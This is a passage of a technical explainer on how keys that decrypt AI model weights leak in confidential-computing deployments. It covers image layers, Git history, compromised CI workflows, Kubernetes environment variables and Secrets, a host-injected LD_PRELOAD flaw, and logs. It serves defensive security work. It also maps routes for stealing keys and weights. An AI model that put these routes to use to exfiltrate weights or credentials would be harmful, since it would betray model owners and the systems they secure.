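# How decryption keys and plaintext model weights leak through logs, crash dumps and debugging tools

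## What does attestation-gated key release protect, and where can a secret still escape?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and a copy of them is effectively a copy of the model. An owner who wants to run a model on somebody else's computers can encrypt the weights for storage and transport, but running the model normally requires decrypted weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, sets aside methods that compute on encrypted numbers as too immature at this scale. The weights therefore have to be decrypted at some point on a machine that the owner does not control.

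The usual defense is confidential computing, which runs a program or virtual machine in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates it from the computer's other software and administrators. In attestation-gated key release, the owner keeps the decryption key elsewhere and sends it only after the hardware has produced signed evidence of what software is running. This is good at establishing that approved software on approved hardware is requesting the key, but it does much less to protect the key afterwards. The key can still leak through the program's logs, crash dumps, temporary files or the settings it reads from its environment, without anyone defeating the hardware.

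Here, the host is the untrusted machine, including its operating system, its administrators and its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). The guest is the protected system running on the host. A confidential VM is a guest that runs as a virtual machine, on hardware that encrypts its private memory and blocks the host from accessing it. A confidential container is a container, or a group of containers, inside a confidential VM. In Kubernetes, which is commonly used to manage clusters of containers, a group like this is called a pod.

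### One start-up, step by step

Before the machine is turned on, the model owner generates a data key, a symmetric key typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts the weights with it. A second key, the key-encryption key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The key-encryption key stays inside a key management service (KMS), a server that performs operations with its keys without handing them out. The encrypted weights can then be kept in fairly ordinary storage. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists a registry, an object store or an encrypted volume as the options.

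Next the platform operator boots the guest. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the firmware, the firmware hashes the operating system, and so on up, producing a measurement that serves as a fingerprint of the loaded software and settings. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the measured chain runs from the bootloader through the kernel and drivers to the inference server, the program that answers requests with the model. Changing any of them changes the measurement. For containers, the measurement also covers initdata, which Red Hat's *An overview of confidential containers on OpenShift bare metal* (2026) describes as a block of start-up configuration that can include the rules on whether anybody may run commands inside the container. An administrator therefore cannot loosen those rules and still present the approved measurement.

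The next step is attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of what the TEE has loaded and how it is configured. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a verifier that sends the guest a nonce (a random number used once). The guest returns evidence from the CPU and GPU bound to that nonce, so that nobody can replay an old answer. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version, the evidence also includes the guest's short-lived public key. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values that the parties registered beforehand. It rejects evidence that is stale or shows unexpected firmware, an unknown measurement, a disabled security feature or a GPU in the wrong mode.

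If the evidence passes, the KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it under the guest's short-lived public key. The host relays the encrypted key but cannot read it. The guest decrypts the key and keeps it in its own memory.

Finally, the guest fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in its private memory on the CPU side, and copies them to the GPU. The data is encrypted in transit because the connection between the two is untrusted. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the GPU must still hold plaintext in its own memory to work on it. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, keeps the weights there for as long as the process runs.

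Designs differ in who checks the attestation evidence and where the key goes. In *EnclaveX* (2026), the service that issues keys runs in its own TEE, and the user attests that service before giving it a policy. Cohere's documentation for its encrypted model service describes two options: either the customer's own proxy checks the evidence or Intel's attestation service does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also sketch a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the key, and software on the CPU just forwards ciphertext. That would remove most of the routes by which a key leaks from CPU memory. In the NVIDIA flow above, by contrast, the key goes into the confidential VM.

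The step that matters most for leaks is the hand-over of the secret to the application. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* divides key release for containers into seven steps, and in the seventh a component inside the guest gives the plaintext secret to the application's container. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count it as an advantage of a KMS that decryption depends on having permission to use a key rather than on knowing it. With wrapped keys, this holds only until the key is released, because the KMS hands over the data key instead of decrypting the weights itself. After that, anyone who knows the 32-byte key can use it on any computer without attestation. This use won't appear in the KMS's logs, which record requests to unwrap a key, because a thief with a copy makes no request.

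Keys can also escape through the release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, edits the KMS policy to grant himself access, and decrypts the weights without needing access to a TEE. Red Hat's key-release software includes a "permissive" profile for development that grants every request. If a team used this profile in production, attestation would still run but would not restrict who gets the keys.

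### What memory encryption covers, and what it does not

A host that reads the guest's private memory gets ciphertext. Under the guarantee defined in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the host's operating system and hypervisor never possess the keys. Gu and colleagues explain that each confidential VM has its own temporary key, and that a circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts and decrypts data as it moves between the processor and memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the protection as also covering the guest's processor registers. On an ordinary server, an administrator with full rights can copy a virtual machine's memory and search it for keys. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists that attack among those the design stops, along with taking unencrypted weights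 off a disk and attaching standard debugging tools to the workload.

The protection applies to a region of memory, though, and information can leave it. Network cards and disks cannot read the guest's private pages, so the guest sends data by copying it into a staging buffer in shared memory, which the memory encryption does not cover. Gu and colleagues say that software in the guest generally encrypts the data before copying it, using Transport Layer Security (TLS) for network traffic and the Linux disk-encryption format LUKS for storage. The memory hardware does not check that the data has been encrypted. If a program prints its key to standard output and the container system forwards that output to the host, the host receives the key as readable text. A 2023 draft of the kernel document, posted to the kernel developers' mailing list (LKML), lists shared pages, device access and direct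 calls to the hypervisor among the interfaces that the hardware leaves exposed.

Attestation does not catch a program that leaks secrets, because a measurement identifies the software but does not show whether it is safe. Suppose a developer leaves a debugging line in the inference server that prints the data key. The image still has a stable hash, and once the owner registers that hash as approved, the verifier will release the key to the faulty server on every start. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against logging by the application itself or vulnerable code inside the guest. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) leaves it to users to decide where their logs go and whether anyone may start new processes in the container.

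As a remedy, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the model owner should be able to audit the program by tracing the path of the weights through it and confirming that nothing logs them or copies them out. This is the right requirement, but it is hard to meet because the code that touches a key includes the language runtime, third-party libraries and the kernel's crash handling, most of which the model owner did not write.

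Default storage handling can expose secrets. When a Kubernetes workload requests a persistent disk, the worker node (the host, in the terms used above) normally formats and mounts the volume itself. Red Hat warns that the node can then read the volume, so encryption has to happen inside the confidential container. Similarly, if a TLS connection ends at a proxy outside the TEE, the proxy can read the plaintext. The documentation of NVIDIA FLARE, a system for training models across several organisations, states that putting an application in a confidential VM does not by itself protect a model, and mentions saved checkpoints as one way the model can leak.

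### 140 gigabytes against 32 bytes

The two things worth stealing differ enormously in size. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes:

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Copying a 140-gigabyte model (70 billion parameters at 16 bits each) over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 3.1 hours. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest current models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and copying one trillion parameters at the same precision would take about 44 hours. The data key for either model is 32 bytes, which takes less than three millionths of a second to send over the same connection. Written in hexadecimal, the key is 64 characters and fits in one log line.

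Some defences rely on the size of the weights and do not protect the key. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes limiting the rate of outbound traffic so that weights this large take a long time to steal, and treating unusual bandwidth use as a warning of theft. At 1 megabit per second, stealing the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would take about 13 days, but the key would still leave in a fraction of a millisecond, within traffic the operator expects. Searching for the key by content is also difficult, because a random key in hexadecimal looks just like a SHA-256 hash, and container system logs contain many of those.

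A leaked key, unlike leaked weights, is useful only with a copy of the ciphertext, so the danger depends on who has the key. A stranger who finds it in a public bug report may have no access to the encrypted files. The operator of the host usually does, because the operator also runs the storage that holds them. The design treats that storage as safe to expose because its contents are encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the storage buckets.

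The encrypted weights and their key need not leak at the same time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who steal encrypted weights and keep them until they can decrypt them. A key in an old log archive would let them do so. Changing keys after the theft does not protect the stolen copy, which the old data key still decrypts. Replacing the key-encryption key changes only the wrapping around the data key, and re-encrypting the weights under a new data key protects only the new copies.

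### Who may read a leak

"The host" is a useful abstraction for hardware designers, but a leaked secret reaches particular people. NVIDIA's threat model speaks of anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network, data centre or support function. In practice the readers include:

- The cloud operator, whose staff run the machines, the disks and usually the monitoring.
- The cluster administrator, who can see how jobs are configured and what they print. The Kubernetes edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* relies on the platform operator to keep sensitive payloads out of logs, which is an uncomfortable thing to ask of a party that the same design forbids to see keys or weights.
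- A support engineer, perhaps at another company, who receives a bundle of logs or a memory dump with a fault report.
- A telemetry vendor, if the operator sends logs and performance traces to an outside service. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* gives the model provider control over which events the workload emits and the platform operator control over whether to collect them. A secret that slips into an event is therefore out of the model provider's hands once the workload has emitted it.
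- An intruder who has broken into any of these.
- The next tenant, meaning the customer whose job receives the same memory, disk or GPU afterwards.

All of these people except the intruder can come across a secret without breaking any protections, and they may not know they have it. It is therefore hard to tell when a leak happened or to show that nobody has misused the key.

### Leak routes by moment in the job's life

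Secrets are exposed in different ways as a job goes from build to shutdown. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* recommends tests that mostly check attestation and key release, for example that an unapproved image gets no key. Only one tests the ways into a guest that bypass the attestation gate: remote login, console, debugging tools and a memory dump made through the hypervisor. The table below covers those ways in and the leaks that can happen before and after them. In the table, swap is disk space that an operating system uses when memory runs short. A crash dump is a file holding some or all of a program's memory at the moment it failed. Residue is secret data still readable in memory or storage after the program has finished with it.

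| Moment | What is in readable form | Route out | Likely first reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the image | The data key, or a credential that can fetch it | Source code, image layers, build logs | Developers, users of the image registry |
| Configuring and launching the job | A key supplied as a setting | Environment variable, command-line argument, deployment manifest | Cluster administrator |
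| Key release | The data key, just unwrapped | Debug log, error message, request trace | Cloud operator, telemetry vendor |
| Loading the model | The data key and the decrypted weights | Temporary file, model cache or checkpoint on a volume that the host can read | Cloud operator, intruder with access to storage |
| Serving requests | The weights, and the key if the program kept it | Shell, console, hardware debug flag, profiler or diagnostic endpoint | Cluster administrator, intruder |
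| Memory shortage or suspension | Any page of memory holding a key or weights | Swap, hibernation file | Anyone who can read the disk |
| Failure | Whatever the program had in memory | Crash dump, automatic error report | Support engineer |
| Shutdown and reuse | Residue in CPU memory, GPU memory or files | Memory that nobody overwrote, files that nobody deleted | Next tenant, cloud operator |

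## How do keys end up in container images, source code and build systems?

Developers usually write the inference server, package it and prepare the weights on ordinary laptops and build servers, which no TEE protects. If the data key passes through those machines, copies can end up in container images, source code and build records. These systems keep old versions by design, so deleting a key from the current version usually leaves it in an earlier one.

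Docker, the most common container software, builds an image by following a list of instructions called a Dockerfile. It saves the file changes from each instruction as a layer, and *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) describes the finished image as a stack of these layers. Suppose one instruction copies a key file into the image, the next uses it to decrypt a test model, and a third deletes it. The third layer only hides the file, so anyone who downloads the image can still unpack the key from the first layer.

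Keys can also persist outside the image's layers. If a developer passes a key as a build argument (a value supplied on the command line for one build), Docker records it in the image's history next to the instruction that used it. An environment variable set in the Dockerfile goes into the image's configuration, a small file that an attacker can download without the rest of the image, as Dahlmanns and colleagues point out. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) describes developers who accidentally leak secrets by keeping them in a file named .env and then copying the whole project folder into the image.

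Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, keeps every saved change (a commit), so a key deleted from the code last year is still in the earlier commits. Rewriting the history does not remove the key from copies that other people have already made. Notebooks, in which many researchers write and run code, save each result beside the code that produced it, so a key printed once while debugging is saved in the file. Build caches keep layers for reuse, and build artifacts, the files that a build leaves for download, may include whatever was in the working folder.

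### Why attestation cannot help afterwards

Attestation controls access to the KMS's copy of the key but does not protect a copy in a registry or repository. It also would not reveal a key inside an approved image, because the image passes attestation whether or not it contains one.

The exposed secret is often a credential for the KMS or the cloud account rather than the data key. If the KMS releases the key only to requesters that pass attestation, a thief with the credential still needs an approved guest, unless the credential also allows the thief to edit the release policy and remove that condition.

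### What scans of registries and repositories found

The most carefully documented measurement dates from 2022, when Dahlmanns and colleagues examined 337,171 container images from Docker Hub, the largest public registry, and from 8,076 privately run registries that they found open to the internet. They searched the files and environment variables for text patterns typical of private keys and of API secrets (credentials for calling an online service), then discarded test keys and examples from documentation. They found 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets in 28,621 images, or 8.5 percent of those examined.

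In October 2022, 275,269 internet hosts were using 740 of those private keys to identify themselves. About 30 percent of the private keys came from layers in which installing a remote-login server had generated a key automatically, so some developers probably never knew they had published one. Dahlmanns and colleagues chose the Docker Hub images through search terms and examined one version per repository, so the 8.5 percent is a reasonable rough estimate for all public images, not a precise rate. For ethical reasons they did not test whether the API secrets worked.

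The newer figures come from Flare, GitGuardian and Wiz, security companies that sell scanning or monitoring products and so benefit when the problem looks large. In research for Flare, Morag found 10,456 images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025 that held at least one exposed key, and 42 percent of them held five or more secrets. Because the 10,456 figure is a count rather than a share of the images scanned, it does not show whether the rate has risen or fallen since 2022.

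GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. It also reports that public commits grew by 42.7 percent, to 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent and the record total reflects the growth in commits. Leaked credentials for AI services grew faster than commits, by 81 percent to 1,275,105.

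Wiz examined the 50 AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list and found that 65 percent had leaked verified secrets on GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*. One of the leaking companies had no public repositories, which suggests that checking a company's official code is not enough to find its leaks. Morag similarly found company secrets in the personal Docker Hub accounts of employees and contractors.

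### How a compromised build exposes its secrets

A build system automatically tests and packages software when somebody changes the code. In GitHub's build system, GitHub Actions, the list of steps is called a workflow and the machine that carries them out is called a runner. GitHub sends the runner the secrets the workflow needs, such as a password for the image registry. Many workflows include ready-made steps by outside developers, known as actions, which run on the same machine that holds those secrets.

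In March 2025 an attacker took over tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists which files have changed. More than 23,000 projects used it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *GitHub action compromise exposes secret tokens in build logs*. Workflows often refer to an action by a version label, or tag. The attacker redirected existing tags to malicious code, so projects ran it at their next build without having changed anything. The security company Fluid Attacks says the code read secrets from the runner process's memory and printed them in the build log, which for many public projects anyone could read. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* quotes a finding that there was no evidence the secrets were also sent to a remote server.

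*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub tokens and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets. CISA also added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In May 2026 an attacker used the same method on another action, actions-cool/issues-helper, but sent the secrets to a server. The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) reports that the attack affected every workflow that referred to the action by version tag. Only workflows that used the full hash of a known-good commit were unaffected.

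In larger campaigns in 2026, attackers used stolen developer credentials to edit workflows directly, so they didn't need to compromise an action. In October, the GhostAction campaign used about 1,900 hijacked accounts to add secret-stealing workflows to more than 30,000 repositories, according to ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*. Its code also searched the complete Git history for credentials that developers had deleted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*.

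The wfx-loot attack, named by the security company Aikido, followed a month later. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) gives Aikido's count of 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 repositories. The repository figure counts harmless test requests that the attacker used to check whether an account could make changes. A separate count by the company SafeDep, reported in *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), found malicious changes in 8,093 repositories. Aikido confirmed that the code ran in more than 1,800, a figure that Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later put at about 1,970. All these counts cover public projects. The attacker usually reversed the change within a minute and deleted the run with its logs, so a repository may have been compromised even if its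 owner finds nothing suspicious.

The wfx-loot script copied the repository's contents, its last 100 commits and recent build artifacts as well as its stored secrets. On runners that companies operate themselves, it could also collect cloud credentials from the virtual machine. A job that encrypts 140 gigabytes of weights would probably use one of these runners, since GitHub's standard runners have small disks.

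A single stolen repository credential can lead to control of a company's cloud account. In August 2025 unknown attackers planted credential-stealing code in nx, a widely used software package. A group that Google calls UNC6426 then used a developer's GitHub token stolen in that attack to break into a company's systems. The company had configured Amazon's cloud to accept identity tokens from its GitHub builds, and the build role had far more permissions than it needed. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes how the group used this role to make itself an administrator in less than 72 hours, then read stored files and decrypted application keys. If the same account had held encrypted weights and controlled the KMS policy for their key, the group could have taken the weights and given itself permission to decrypt them.

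### Service credentials and weight-decryption keys

None of these scans or incidents includes a confirmed leak of a key that decrypts model weights. Nearly all the secrets identified are credentials for logging in to services. There are two possible exceptions. Morag groups login secrets with unspecified "encryption" in a category covering 103 Docker Hub accounts, and the reports on UNC6426 do not specify what the application keys protected.

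The best-known case at an AI company also involved a service credential. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published on GitHub an API key that could query at least 60 fine-tuned or private models, some apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. In July an employee of the US government's DOGE office published another xAI key, which KrebsOnSecurity says gave access to more than four dozen models. With either key, a stranger could send prompts and read the answers, but KrebsOnSecurity does not suggest that the keys could download or decrypt the weights.

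A service credential can still expose weights if it gives access to an unencrypted copy. Morag's search included tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers store models, and a token with read access to a private model there is enough to download it. If the weights were encrypted, a thief with such a token would get only ciphertext and would also need the data key.

The fact that no weight keys have been found is only weak evidence that none have leaked. Few organisations may have used attestation-gated release for long, and a company that lost such a key would have little reason to announce it. Scanners are also poor at recognising these keys. The theft of service credentials by these routes is well documented, but for now the theft of a weight key is an inference from the design. A malicious workflow could have obtained a data key stored as an ordinary GitHub secret by requesting it.

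xAI could end the exposure by revoking its API key, but replacing a leaked data key doesn't protect ciphertext that a thief has already copied, because the old key still decrypts it. Even when a credential can be revoked, its owner often only deletes the exposed copy. Morag found that about a quarter of developers removed an exposed secret from Docker Hub within two days, but most of them left the credential working.

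### Keeping the key out of the build

Building an inference image normally doesn't require the data key, because the guest receives it after attestation. Builds do need other secrets, such as a password for downloading private code. Docker can mount such a secret as a temporary file for a single instruction and leave that file out of the image's layers and history. This prevents the accidental copies described earlier, as long as the instruction doesn't print the secret or write it to another file. Malicious code running in that step can still read the secret.

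Pinning third-party actions to a full commit hash prevents an attacker from changing the code a workflow runs by moving a tag. It would not have stopped GhostAction or wfx-loot, because their operators could edit the workflow itself.

With short-lived identity tokens, a build system doesn't need a stored password. It signs a statement of which workflow is running, and a cloud provider or package registry exchanges that statement for access that soon expires. After attackers tried to steal publishing tokens from GitHub workflows, PyPI (2025), the main registry for Python packages, invalidated the affected projects' tokens and recommended Trusted Publishers, its version of this method. A thief can't use an expired token found in an old log, but code running inside the build can use a token while it is still valid. The wfx-loot script created long-lived Amazon keys and added new sign-in credentials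 to Azure applications, and these keep working even after every original secret is changed. The build's role therefore needs narrow permissions. For model weights, it could be allowed to wrap a new data key but not to unwrap one or edit the release policy.

It is safer to encrypt the weights inside an attested builder. The owner starts a confidential VM that contains little besides an encryption program, checks its attestation, and sends it the weights over an encrypted connection. The program generates the data key in private memory, encrypts the weights, has the KMS wrap the key, and outputs only the ciphertext and the wrapped key. The ordinary build system never handles the plaintext key, so a stolen image, log or artifact cannot contain it. This conclusion is reasoned from the design and holds only if the encryption program is sound. If an attacker has compromised the system that built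 the program, the owner may approve a measurement of malicious code.

Scanning is a useful second check, but it works best on secrets with a recognisable format. Dahlmanns and colleagues initially found 74,460 distinct matches for cloud credentials among the files in their container images, but only 2,880 remained after their checks. They dropped the rules that matched a service's name followed by a fixed number of characters, because those rules also matched ordinary hashes. A data key stored in a settings file as a name followed by 64 hexadecimal characters looks much the same. Scanners can also miss API keys in unfamiliar formats. GitGuardian says that Push Protection, GitHub's filter for blocking secrets before they enter a repository, is much more likely to miss keys from newer AI vendors.

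Owners can make their keys easier to find by storing each one as text with a distinctive prefix and adding a scanning rule that matches the prefix. The rule catches a key pasted into source code or a settings file, but misses one that a program has stripped of its prefix and saved as 32 raw bytes in a binary file.

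## What happens to a key passed in an environment variable, argument or manifest?

Even if the build system never handles the data key, the inference server still needs it at start-up. Most server software accepts settings as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program at launch. In Kubernetes, the developer lists these variables in a manifest, a text file that describes the job. A key in the manifest passes through cluster software outside the TEE before it reaches the server.

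### From the manifest to the process

Suppose a manifest sets a variable called WEIGHTS_KEY to the 64 hexadecimal characters of a data key. When the developer submits the file, Kubernetes stores the job's description, including the key, in the cluster's database, etcd. Anybody with permission to view the job can read the key. The usual command for submitting manifests, kubectl apply, also attaches a second copy of the whole file to the stored job. If the job is a Deployment, the normal type for a long-running server, Kubernetes keeps up to ten old versions by default, so replacing the key in the manifest leaves the old key in the database and its backups.

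Kubernetes then assigns the job to a worker node. An agent on that node passes the settings to the container runtime (the program that starts containers), which writes them to a configuration file on the host. For a confidential container, a host program then sends the same settings into the guest, where another agent starts the inference server. The host handles the key as readable text at each of these steps.

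Inside the guest, the kernel places the variables in the new process's memory, in the environment block. Linux presents this block as a file under /proc, which root and other programs running as the same user can normally read. If the program deletes the variable, the original text usually stays in the block. Child processes inherit the variables by default, so an inference server that starts one worker process for each of eight GPUs makes eight more copies of the key, and any compiler or download tool it launches gets one too.

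Many teams keep the key out of the manifest by storing it in a Kubernetes Secret, a separate object that the manifest refers to by name. This makes the manifest safe to share, but Kubernetes stores the Secret in the same database as the manifest. By default it does not encrypt the Secret, and only encodes it in Base64, a reversible way of writing binary data as text. The node looks up the value before starting the container, so the rest of the key's path is unchanged. Confidential DevHub's *Attestation*, a tutorial for confidential containers, points out that anyone with administrator access can read ordinary cluster secrets. Encrypting the database protects the key if a disk or backup is stolen, but an administrator can still request the value through Kubernetes.

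All copies of the key outside the guest exist before the inference server starts, so the host could read the key even if the guest would have failed attestation.

Some secrets take this path because a host component needs them. Confidential Containers' *Features*, documentation for an open-source project that runs Kubernetes pods in confidential VMs, gives the example of registry passwords, which a host component needs to fetch an image's metadata. Because the host then has the password, the project recommends encrypting the image.

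### Arguments, boot settings and initdata

A key written as a command-line argument in the manifest passes through the same database and host files. While the program runs, the argument is easier to read than an environment variable, because by default any user who can see a process can also see its full command line. Monitoring tools routinely collect these command lines. If an administrator types the command by hand, the shell may also save it in a history file.

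The kernel has its own command line, which sets options at boot. Every program on the machine can read it, including unprivileged ones, according to the documentation of systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. In Confidential Containers, developers can set these options in the manifest, so the host can read them too.

A data key should not go in initdata, the measured block of start-up configuration, because anybody who can read the manifest can decode it. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on bare-metal servers* tells the user to compress the initdata file, convert it to Base64 and paste it into the manifest. Attestation reveals any change to initdata but does not hide its contents. The manual still recommends initdata for "sensitive or workload-specific data" and lists a cryptographic key for authentication among its possible contents. Initdata is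 suitable for server addresses, certificates and access rules.

### Why developers use environment variables anyway

Every common programming language can read environment variables, and a team can use them to run the same image in testing and production with different settings. The widely followed "twelve-factor" convention for building web services recommends them for any setting that varies between deployments, partly because this keeps credentials out of source code. That matters because many secrets end up in public repositories.

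The objections to environment variables are strongest for secrets. systemd's documentation lists inheritance by child processes, size limits and trouble with binary data as reasons to use something else. A reply in the systemd-devel thread *How to get Credential into Environment variable?* called variables an "awful way" to pass credentials. Linux also can't set permissions on individual variables, so a program that can read any of a process's environment can read all of it. Because most variables hold harmless settings, support tools often display the whole set. PHP's standard diagnostic page lists them, and some crash reporters attach them to the report.

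systemd can instead pass a key to a service in a file, with an environment variable holding only the file's location. The kernel checks permissions whenever a program opens the file, systemd removes it when the service stops, and its contents stay in memory that the system can't swap to disk. This protects the key inside the guest, but it doesn't help if the key arrived through the host. systemd can accept credentials from the hypervisor, and the host can read any that arrive unencrypted. For a weight key, software inside the guest needs to create the file after attestation.

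### Sealed secrets

Confidential containers can do this with sealed secrets, which arrived in Confidential Containers' *Release v0.8.0* (2023). The developer creates a normal Kubernetes Secret but fills it with contents the host can't use. Confidential Containers' *Sealed Secrets* describes two types. A vault secret contains only a pointer to a key held by a key broker, the server that releases keys after attestation. An envelope secret contains the wrapped secret itself, which a KMS unwraps.

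Confidential DevHub describes how a pod starts with a vault secret. The developer uploads the key to Trustee, the project's attestation and key-release server, which runs in a separate, trusted cluster. The untrusted cluster stores only the pointer. When the pod starts, software in the guest recognises the pointer, completes attestation and fetches the key. It then replaces the pointer with the key and starts the application, which reads the key like any other secret. Red Hat's *Release notes* list sealed secrets as part of its generally available product for Microsoft's Azure cloud.

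Sealed secrets hide the key from the host during delivery, but the application can still expose it afterwards. The sample manifest for a mounted sealed secret prints the key to standard output, so it is dangerous to copy beyond a demonstration. Developers can also choose to receive the key as an environment variable, which child processes normally inherit.

Red Hat's example for encrypting a disk passes the disk's passphrase in an environment variable to a helper container that keeps running beside the application. The two containers can see each other's processes, and the application reaches the disk through the helper's entry under /proc. Linux applies the same permission check to that entry as to the helper's environment, so the application can probably read the passphrase too.

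An attacker can also tamper with the pointer. In January 2026 Confidential Containers still noted that sealed secrets had no integrity protection and carried a fake signature as a placeholder. Confidential DevHub argues that tampering does little harm, because the pointer sets neither Trustee's address nor its release policy. At worst, an altered pointer would point to a key that doesn't exist or that a strict policy refuses to release.

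This protects well against an attacker who wants to steal the existing key, but not against one who replaces the pointer with a plaintext value of their own. If the guest accepted that value as a disk passphrase, it would encrypt its disk with a passphrase the attacker knows. This attack is an inference from the design, and a policy inside the guest that checks the container's settings could block it.

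A larger gap is that the key may go to the wrong program. Confidential Containers warns that, by default, guests running different container images can produce the same measurement. The owner can close the gap with an agent policy, a set of rules in initdata that limits what the host may ask the guest to do. One of the project's example policies accepts only an image with a particular hash. Red Hat's sample policy accepts every request to create a container, and its check of image signatures is optional. Without that check, a host could use the same configuration to start its own image and have the sealed secret delivered to that image. Tinfoil, which hosts confidential containers, has its key server match each set of secrets to one code repository, release and web domain.

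A program can also request the key after attestation, so the key never appears in an environment variable or a file. In Confidential Containers, the program sends this request to a small web service inside the guest. Every container in the pod can reach that service, so a compromised helper container could request the same key.

The table compares the methods, assuming that the release policy is sound and that the program doesn't leak the key later.

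| Delivery method | Who can read the key outside the guest | Who can read it inside the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable set in the manifest | Cluster administrator, host administrator, anyone with the manifest or a database backup | The program, its child processes, other programs running as the same user, root |
| Mounted Kubernetes Secret | Cluster administrator, host administrator, anyone with an unencrypted database backup | Programs that the file's permissions allow, root |
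| File in guest memory, created after attestation | Only the operator of the key broker | Programs that the file's permissions allow, root |
| Fetch by the program after attestation | Only the operator of the key broker | The program, root, and any other program that can make the same request |

### When the host supplies the variables

A host that can't read a guest's environment may still be able to write to it. The security company Trail of Bits found such a flaw while auditing WhatsApp's Private Processing, in which Meta runs AI features such as message summaries inside confidential VMs so that its own staff can't read the messages. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) rate the flaw as high severity in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (finding TOB-WAPI-13).

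When a guest started, the host attached a virtual disk holding certificates and settings. The guest copied a predefined set of files from the disk into its own file system. systemd then loaded one of those files as environment variables for a service that set up a telemetry connection. The measurement did not cover the disk, and the guest did not validate its contents.

This was dangerous because some variables change what code a program runs. On Linux, LD_PRELOAD names a library to load before the program's own code, which is useful for debugging. Anyone who could alter the disk could set this variable and put the library on it, because the copying rules accepted any file whose name matched a certain pattern. The guest would then run the library with root privileges.

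Hess and colleagues describe a scenario in which a Meta engineer with access to the host uses the library to replace the main service with a copy that sends users' data out through the logs. Attestation would still succeed because the measurement would match the approved software. The confidential VMs with GPUs had the same weakness. The finding was about private messages, but code running as root in an inference guest could also take the data key or the decrypted weights.

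Meta fixed the flaw before launch, and Trail of Bits does not report that anyone exploited it. Trail of Bits gives two slightly different accounts of the fix. According to Hess and colleagues, the guest now accepts only a fixed set of variables, and their values can contain at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes a similar limit on characters and explicit checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

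The fixed set is the stronger protection, because a list of forbidden names fails if its author forgets one. PYTHONPATH, for example, can change which code a Python program loads. The character limit also helps, since a value without slashes can't contain a full file path. For the longer term, Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta stop passing outside data in environment variables and give programs configuration files instead. A setting in a configuration file can't trigger LD_PRELOAD, although the program still has to check the setting.

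Trail of Bits recommends, as a general rule, that a TEE either measure every piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially malicious. Before using settings from a cloud provider's metadata service, systemd measures them by recording them in the machine's TPM, a security chip or its virtual equivalent, so that attestation can cover them.

The variables in a Kubernetes manifest also reach the guest from the host. Confidential Containers release notes from 2023 listed unmeasured environment variables as a known limitation. An agent policy can now check them, because the host's request to create a container includes them. Red Hat's sample policy accepts every such request, so a host could add LD_PRELOAD to an approved image. The model owner therefore has to restrict the variables as well as the image before registering the policy's measurement as approved.

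## How do keys get written into logs and telemetry?

Once the guest has the data key, a program inside it can leak the key by printing it. In Kubernetes, whatever a container prints goes into its log, and the usual setup copies that log to the host's disk and often to an outside company. Telemetry, the measurements and traces that software sends out so operators can monitor it, leaves the guest in much the same way.

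### The path of one log line

Suppose an inference server in a confidential container prints "loaded data key" followed by the key's 64 hexadecimal characters. The text goes to standard output, which inside the guest is a pipe, a small buffer that the Kata agent reads. The agent is part of the open-source project Kata Containers, and it starts and manages the containers in the guest. At this point the key is still in encrypted memory.

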